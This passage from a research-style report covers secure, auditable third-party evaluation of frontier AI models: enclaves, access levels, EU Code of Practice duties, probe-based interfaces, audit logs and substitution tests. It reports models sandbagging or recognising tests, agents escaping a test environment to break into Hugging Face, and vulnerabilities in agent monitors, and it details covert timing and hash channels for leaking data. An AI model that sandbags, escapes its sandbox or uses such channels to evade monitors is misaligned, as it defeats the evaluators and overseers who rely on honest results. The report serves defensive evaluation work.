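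In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI asked that evaluators get access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model variants with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. They also asked for steerable endpoints, which would let outside evaluators use a company's own steering to counter a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Finally, they asked that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

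They are concerned about loss of control, especially from models that deceive their developers. They argue that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present, and that training can disguise a model's text more easily than its activations. The results for Mythos Preview support their point that text alone misses some evaluation awareness. But the probes missed one of the two sandbaggers in the auditing game, so access to activations would not by itself make a clean result convincing. Both organisations conduct evaluations and would benefit from wider access, although that does not make their argument wrong.

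Parity doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of techniques. If Anthropic's staff steer a model during safety tests, outsiders can ask to do the same. But a company that never examines its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them either. A strict parity rule could also discourage companies from developing better internal tests. Apollo Research and AVERI partly avoid this problem by also asking for a minimum level of access.

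### What model owners stand to lose

A company might accept all these arguments and still refuse deep access. Charnock and colleagues describe two main concerns, security and capacity. Besides the leaks covered in earlier sections, an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Deep access also takes time from engineers who may be busy preparing a release. A long evaluation could delay the release, or the company might keep changing the model and sell a version that the evaluator never tested.

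An enclave mainly addresses the security concern. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort in both enclave trials, and each new type of request would add more code to review. A company short of staff may therefore prefer a narrow interface even when it trusts the hardware.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to map the security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present an Access–Risk Matrix based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

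| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, chain of thought and logits | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading activations, weights and architecture | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing activations, weights or safeguards | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The matrix usefully shows that text access carries risk, since an evaluator can use ordinary prompts to find ways around a model's safeguards, but it is too coarse to help the company choose an interface. It puts sampled text in the same row as full logits, which reveal a model's hidden width after about 8,200 tokens. It also puts activations in the same row as the weights, and gives direct copying of the weights as a reason for the high theft rating. A probe score computed in the model compartment carries a much lower risk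 of theft.

The row for changing the model has a similar problem because it combines temporary steering with fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Tampering is most dangerous when the altered model goes on to serve customers, but an enclave can delete its copy after the test. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and expect others to refine them. Google, which owns frontier models, supported the project.

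Some of the recommended safeguards suit an enclave well, such as access that expires automatically and environments that data cannot leave. Others, such as logging sessions and reviewing query patterns, would expose the evaluator's secrets. A cap on requests would avoid that problem.

Published papers also define the access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues, who draw on the same three levels, put it in AL2. Charnock and colleagues treat fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only with de facto or full white-box access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore leave out what the institute needs, so it should list the permitted requests and replies instead.

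### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. A Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties, but companies can choose another, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

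The rules on evaluators are in two appendices to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Appendix 3.4 requires the company to give model evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The company must also provide relevant information, computing power, engineering support and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations.

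Appendix 3.5 also requires the company to involve independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The company does not need them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. It also does not need them if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The list of activations, gradients and logits in Appendix 3.4 appears to cover both in-house and external evaluators, because Appendix 3.5 requires that external evaluators receive adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". The Future of Life Institute reads the text the same way in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), but Apollo Research and AVERI describe the list as applying to in-house evaluators.

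External evaluators must also have suitable security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. The Code preserves the company's duty to run background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights. In return, the company must not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, a rule that an enclave can enforce.

The phrase "as appropriate" is vague. The Code does not specify which evaluations need activations or gradients, and it directs companies to take account of the security risks of deep access. A company could therefore give outsiders only text and argue that nothing more was appropriate.

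Other parts of the Code make that argument harder to support for an upper-bound claim. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of missing an ability or being misled by a sandbagging model, and gives fine-tuning as an example. Evaluators must also be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. If those people could fine-tune it, an evaluation based only on prompts would seem to be insufficient.

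Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards that the Code uses to explain "appropriate": AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They treat AL1 as the minimum for frontier models. The Code may require more than that, because under its opening principles appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. On this mapping, that would often mean AL2. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code's text is open to interpretation.

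The security argument for a narrow interface is also weaker if the company has an enclave. The Code lists attested hardware that keeps unreleased weights confidential while in use as one way to protect them, and it also suggests limiting the rate of output. A company that already has these tools would have to explain why it could not offer probe scores through them.

Apollo Research and AVERI have proposed guidelines that define state-of-the-art access. The Code includes an instruction for companies to read it alongside guidance from the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Such guidelines could therefore settle much of the dispute without a new law.

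The AI Office can also compare the access that different evaluators receive. Before releasing a model, the company must send the Office a report describing the access it gave its internal teams and the external evaluators. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If this requirement covers the institute's secret questions, the institute would want to send those samples straight to the Office.

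The Code requires less access after a model is released. The company must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. The Code does not mention activations, gradients or logits at this stage.

### What evaluators have received

Evaluators have had much less time than the Code suggests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. A year later, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which left little time to design new tests or investigate odd results.

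Access to safeguards has sometimes been deeper. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, several versions of their safeguards, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores their filters produced. OpenAI also told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is very easy for the company to give and can alert an evaluator to a serious mistake, but the evaluator has to trust that it is true.

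As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues believed no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. No company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 working days. The Gemini trial later that year returned only text.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations in 2026 still ran through an API. Some evaluators received helpful-only variants or the company's strongest internal models. The paper mainly discusses a different arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

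METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

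During the OpenAI visit, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, which shows that being on site does not guarantee access to a model. They also had so much material that they had to delegate a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The value of these public promises will depend on their terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access for evaluators as for employees doing similar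 work. They also want companies to give a specific reason for refusing any request for information.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that no query interface provides, such as what the company trained the model on and whether anyone had trained it to pass a particular test. But embedded evaluators would probably run their tests on the company's own systems, where secret questions are hard to protect. The institute could use an embedded evaluator to learn about the model's training, and use its 500 questions only in the enclave.

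## How small an auditable interface can be

Suppose the institute announces that the model solved 300 of its 500 questions. A regulator or a rival company may want to check the result without seeing the questions or the weights. The evaluation is auditable if such an outsider can confirm three things:

- The model identified in the attestation produced the answers.
- Only permitted requests and replies passed between the compartments.
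- The published score follows from the answers.

Public agencies face the same problem when they use secret language models to help assess grant applications. Applicants who knew the model and the scoring rubric could tailor their applications to them, but the process still has to be open to challenge. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) also proposes an enclave with attestation for this case.

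For the first check, a trusted program can hash the weights file as it loads, which shows that the right file is present. But the file could contain two models, and the serving code could send the institute's questions to the weaker one without changing the hash. To rule this out, someone has to read the serving code or test what it does.

### What a smaller interface hides

Each type of request the parties remove reduces the amount of code to review and the number of ways information can leak. This helps because the review has to be thorough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends specifying, auditing and signing the code inside the enclave in advance for the most dangerous models.

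A smaller interface can also hide cheating. Suppose the serving code replaces some of the model's answers with "I can't help with that". A harness that receives only text would record a refusal. If it can also score strings, it can measure how likely the model was to write that sentence. A log-probability of −40 would show that the model almost certainly did not write it.

A hidden system prompt is harder to notice. Finlayson and colleagues showed that full logits reveal a change of system prompt, but those logits also reveal the model's hidden width. A scoring call returns much less. If it showed that the model gives a low probability to every answer about software flaws, the institute could not tell whether the cause was a hidden instruction or ignorance.

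The hidden width is a rough check on the model's identity, since a much smaller substitute would usually have a smaller width. An interface that keeps the width secret removes this check, so the parties need other evidence, which can come from code review, a record of the run and a later replay of part of it.

### An interface with three calls

The table specifies a small interface for the institute's evaluation. The limits are illustrative, and the parties would adjust them to the test.

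| Call | What the harness sends | What it receives | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | A prompt of up to 4,000 tokens, a temperature of 0, 0.5 or 1, and an answer limit of up to 1,000 tokens | The text, including the raw chain of thought, and a code for "finished", "reached the limit" or "failed" | 6,000 calls |
| Score | A prompt of up to 4,000 tokens and a string of up to 200 | The string's log-probability at temperature 1, to two decimal places, from 0 to −655.35 | 100,000 calls, with at most 100 strings after the same text |
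| Probe | A text of up to 5,000 tokens, a position in it and a probe number from 1 to 20 | A whole number from 0 to 255 | 200,000 calls |

A short program called the gate sits between the two compartments. It hashes the weights as they load, passes on requests that fit the table, rejects all others and keeps the log. Both sides read the gate's code in full, even if they hide parts of their own code.

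The prompt can include the beginning of the model's answer, and this alone lets the harness edit the chain of thought, as in the experiment on o3. The gate sets the random seed from the call's number in the log, so nobody can pick a favorable seed and each repeated attempt is a new sample. During setup, the harness sends pairs of prompts for each probe, and the model compartment calculates and stores the probe's direction. The gate then stops accepting new probes.

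The sampled text could carry up to 102 million bits, or 97% of the total capacity, while the scores and the probe results could each carry up to 1.6 million. The parties limit the score and probe calls more tightly because they return numbers directly from the model's computation, which are easier to use for reconstructing the model.

Suppose question 212 is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, and the model behaves like the toy model. The harness sends the question with a sample call at temperature 1. The gate checks the length, the temperature and the remaining budget. The model happens to sample "B", so the harness marks the answer wrong.

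The harness then requests the score of "A" and receives −0.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. It adds 0.64 to a running total, so the unlucky draw does not affect its estimate of the model's average score. It then requests the evaluation-awareness probe's score on the last token of the question. The raw score is 5.5, which the interface returns as 155 on a scale that starts at −10 and rises in steps of 0.1. This is above the threshold of 140, so the harness counts the question as one in which the model may have recognised a test.

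After 500 questions, the harness sends the release program the number of correct answers, the average probability to two decimal places and the number of probe alarms. The three results together can carry about 25 bits.

This interface can support lower-bound claims, comparisons between models and estimates of rare outputs. If the company loads a helpful-only variant, the interface can also support an upper-bound claim that assumes the model is cooperating. It cannot support an upper bound for a model suspected of sandbagging, because evaluators cannot use it to fine-tune or steer the model. Evaluators also learn little about the finished product unless the company loads the product's system prompt and safety filters.

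### The audit record

The gate records every request and reply in a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who altered an entry would also have to alter every later entry. If the gate publishes the final hash outside the enclave, nobody can later change the log without being caught. The chain cannot show that the gate recorded the messages correctly. Evidence for that comes from the attestation and from the people who read the gate's code.

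The entries contain commitments instead of the messages. The gate makes each commitment by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the message and hashing the two together. The hash hides the message, but the gate cannot later substitute a different message, because its hash would not match. The salt is needed because many messages are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash the letters A, B, C and D and see which hash matched the entry for the model's answer.

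The gate has to choose the salts. Otherwise, the harness could leak the model's hidden width by trying about 16,000 salts until the first 14 bits of the final hash encoded it.

The parties also need to agree on who can open the commitments. The institute can keep the salts for its own prompts. Access to the answers is harder to settle, because they often repeat the question and may contain information that the release rules would withhold. The gate could encrypt them so that opening them requires a key from each side. If someone disputes the score, both sides send their keys to a fresh enclave, which grades the recorded answers again and reports only whether the total matches.

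The company should treat the encrypted file as a delayed release, because it contains every answer in full. The parties can agree to destroy the keys after a set date. They might instead open part of the record once the institute has retired its questions and the model is obsolete.

A complete record of one run does not show how many other runs took place. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which an AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best result. Publishing the best of 27 runs can mislead even if the model stays the same. If the model has a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of the institute's set and a 30% chance for each question in the other half, its best run will typically score about 3.5 percentage points above its average. The gate should therefore publish an entry at the start of each run, so that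 outsiders can see which runs were abandoned.

### Replaying a sample

An outside auditor can test the record by having some of the questions run again. The auditor chooses them at random after the gate has published the final hash, so nobody knows in advance which answers will be checked. The company loads the same weights into a new enclave, the institute supplies the chosen prompts and their salts, and a program reports how many answers match, without anyone having to read the questions.

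If someone altered 50 of the 500 answers, replaying 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they altered only five, the chance would fall to 27%, but five answers can change the score by at most one percentage point, which is less than its standard error.

Replaying the answers with the original serving code would not expose a second model hidden in the weights file, because that code would use the second model again. The auditor could instead use a simple implementation of the model written to be easy to read. It might be far slower than the company's serving code, but it only has to process 30 answers. A neutral reviewer could read this shorter program rather than the full serving code, which may contain thousands of lines that only add speed.

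Rounding differences can make two programs produce different text even when both run the model faithfully. The auditor can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer back through the model and checking each token separately, given the recorded text before it.

In the toy model, the seed fixes a random number that determines the token. The token is A if the number is below 0.644, B if it is from 0.644 to 0.881, C if it is from 0.881 to 0.968, and D if it is above 0.968. The auditor can check whether the recorded token is the one the number gives. If the number falls within 0.001 of a boundary, the auditor accepts the token on either side. This would happen for about 0.6% of tokens, or roughly one in a 200-token answer.

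A real model has far more tokens and therefore more boundaries. The parties would need to measure how much its probabilities vary between honest runs and set the margin accordingly. If the margin is too wide, a dishonest company gains some freedom to choose between tokens, but it still could not insert an answer to which the model assigned a very low probability.

The repeatable-output modes described earlier reduce the need for a margin when the hardware and software stay the same. Scores and probe results are also easier to replay than text because no later step depends on them, so the auditor can accept a difference of 0.01 in a log-probability.

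### Testing for a substitute after release

The enclave's record cannot show which model the company later sells. An outsider can test this by collecting answers from the public service and checking whether they look like the evaluated model's output.

The most recent test of this kind is *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. It is designed for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper substitute. The auditor feeds each answer through the genuine model and measures the surprisal of every token, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed. The test then compares the total with what the genuine model's own answers would produce on average:

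z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

In the toy model, a token has an average surprisal of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.79. If an answer has 30 tokens, each with those same probabilities, its expected surprisal is 28.4 and its standard deviation is 4.3. If a substitute's answer has a surprisal of 43.4, its z-score is about 3.5.

Honest providers can also produce surprising answers, for example by using a higher temperature. A higher temperature affects the whole batch, while a substitute affects only the answers it writes. The test therefore starts by finding the temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain.

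The researchers ran the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. The next table shows how often the test detected some of the substitutes. The percentages in the headings are the share of requests that went to the substitute.

| Claimed model and substitute | Longest answer | 5%, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
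|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 tokens | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| The same | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

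A few hundred requests are usually enough to detect a model from another family. An older version of the same model is harder to detect, and in one case the test failed almost completely, even though it had detected the same older version when another provider served it. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence against substitution if the company's most likely substitute is its own previous release.

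Earlier tests did worse in the same comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that uses one answer to each of 100 prompts and compares each with 100 answers from the genuine model. *API-TAIL* recalibrated this test to tolerate the same range of honest settings as its own. With 200 short answers, the recalibrated test never detected a 10% substitution by the older Qwen model. An independent comparison would be useful, because *API-TAIL* was assessing a competitor to its own method.

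Compressed versions of a model are even harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of copies stored with 8-bit numbers. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although earlier work had used the same approach to tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model to identify itself could reveal its family, but produced reliable answers about its size or compression less than 5% of the time.

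The institute's main obstacle is that *API-TAIL* needs the genuine model's weights. The company could load them into an enclave again, where a fixed program would score 200 answers from the public service and return only the verdict. With the models in the study, 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and scoring the answers took two to eight minutes on one processor. Testing a frontier model would cost more, but probably far less than a new evaluation.

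The institute's requests would have to look like ordinary traffic because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a provider could recognise a known test question and send it to the genuine model. The test also treats a default system prompt as honest variation, so it is not designed to detect a prompt that changes how the product behaves.

### Leaks outside the messages

The timing of messages can reveal information that even a perfect record of them omits. To generate a token, a model normally has to read every weight it uses from memory. At two bytes per weight, the illustrative model's 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bytes. If its processors can read 10 trillion bytes a second, each token takes at least 14 milliseconds. A harness that measures the delay and has the hardware's specifications can therefore estimate the model's size. Removing the harness's clock helps only a little, because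 a program can measure time by counting the calculations it completes.

The machine's operators may learn about the evaluation in a similar way. They cannot read the encrypted messages, but they may see when the processors are busy and how much data moves between them. If refusals take 20 tokens and full answers take 900, the operators could estimate the refusal rate before the institute publishes anything.

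Either side's code could also use these channels deliberately. Suppose the model's hidden width has only 128 plausible values. The harness could reveal the correct one to anyone who knows when the machine stopped, by ending the run in a particular minute within a window of about two hours. It could also send about nine bits by crashing at a particular question, if people outside learn which question it was. The serving code could use the same methods to send the company information about the institute's questions.

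Error messages are easier to control. A message such as "expected a vector of length 8,192" reveals the hidden width, but the sample call's three codes can carry at most 1.6 bits per reply. Memory use also reveals something about the model's size, so the enclave should reserve a fixed amount larger than the model needs.

The usual defence against the other leaks is to make every run look the same. The gate pads each reply to the maximum length and sends it at a fixed time. If a typical answer has 200 tokens and the limit is 1,000, a fixed schedule takes five times as long. At the 415 tokens per second mentioned earlier, the institute's 500 questions would take 20 minutes instead of four, and the full budget of 6,000 sample calls would take about four hours. That delay is acceptable for questions with short answers, but if an agent works for hours on some tasks and minutes on others, a fixed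 schedule would add hours to each short task.

A faster option is to round each answer's length up to 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens. A 200-token answer is then padded to 250 tokens and takes only 25% longer. Four possible lengths can reveal up to two bits per answer, or 1,000 bits over 500 questions. That is negligible compared with the size of the weights but enough to show which questions the model refused.

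Padding timing to a fixed schedule removes the leak, but it also removes a clue that could help the audit. A long hidden system prompt makes each request slightly slower, so unpadded timing could help an evaluator notice it.

These measures do not stop someone who attacks the machine itself. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. An evaluator should therefore be reluctant to let the model's owner run the machine. An owner that controlled it might be able to read the questions and forge the log. A replay on hardware that someone else runs would help reveal a forgery.

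### Published designs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to letting outsiders verify a result from start to finish. In its proposed protocol, the evaluator and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The enclave then receives the encrypted model and test, hashes them, runs the test and produces a single overall result. An attestation binds the result to the hashes, and the enclave publishes the attestation in a public log.

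The protocol also covers the model after release. When a customer sends a prompt, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and returns an attestation with the answer. The attestation links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer, so if the answer reveals a problem the audit missed, the customer can show the attestation to a regulator as evidence. It is much stronger evidence than a statistical test on text, but the company would have to serve its customers from enclaves.

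The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors because its enclave did not support AI processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an AI processor without an enclave. At that speed, the institute's 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of an AI processor, but that ratio matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on the AI processor, imply a ratio of about 48. The trials on NVIDIA's H100 suggest that newer hardware removes most of this extra cost.

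The compressed model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, with 51.4% compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two setups differed in how much text the model could take in. The protocol can prove that a company made the compressed version from the original, but not that the two are equally capable, so an upper-bound claim about one may not hold for the other.

The evaluator and the company have to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was also the cloud provider, Amazon. Outsiders also rely on the regulator's review of the test. Running the audit on several kinds of hardware can reduce dependence on one manufacturer, but an attacker could steal the weights or the questions from any of the extra enclaves. The code to review includes the enclave's software, the test code and the serving code. In this design, the serving code can be public and only the weights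 secret, but publishing that code would be difficult for a company if it reveals the model's architecture.

PySyft, the software used in both enclave trials, combines mock versions of each side's material with a list of functions that hidden code may call. The list includes operations such as adding or multiplying arrays, and an automatic check confirms that the hidden code calls nothing else.

The list helps with the second of the three checks, because the hidden code has no function for sending data out, but it helps much less with the other two. Hidden serving code could use ordinary arithmetic to replace the model's answer, and a hidden scoring function could hide data in a score. So the parties still need narrow release fields and some way to test the answers.

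PySyft also enforces rules on how approved code runs. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, which describes an earlier version of PySyft than the one in the Gemini trial, explains how an owner can tie code to one dataset and allow it to run only once. One example sets a limit of ten runs, after which the code returns nothing. The parties could use the same mechanism for a query budget, but they would have to write their own rules for releasing only aggregates or for a privacy budget. OpenMined still expects people to review the code by hand.

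The amount of review depends on the evaluation. PySyft lets the parties agree on almost any computation, so each new test can bring new code to review. A fixed set of calls takes more work at the start, but the parties can reuse the reviewed interface for the next model. In the Gemini trial, nobody outside Google had checked part of the serving code, so AVERI had to trust Google for that part.

Pour Demain's Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would give evaluators much deeper access than the three calls above. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, its operations include reading activations, steering, analysing how the model routes tokens between its experts, and computing input gradients. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines this interface with an enclave and a controlled release process that limits how much an evaluator can extract. It describes three ways to deploy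 the system, which differ in how they divide trust between the parties.

A standard interface would help because reviewers could examine it once and use it with many companies. But each operation it supports adds code inside the model compartment, where a mistake could expose the weights. The release process would have to contain whatever the interface let through to the harness.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain has also demonstrated its access controls. They write that attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. This is true only if the auditors already have a trustworthy hash of those weights and know that the serving code uses them.

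According to the design paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be implemented and validated. Until someone builds it, nobody can say how much code a reviewer would have to read or how well the interface's limits would resist a determined attacker. The paper proposes a small pilot facility, which could begin with a single operation, such as a probe that returns one number.
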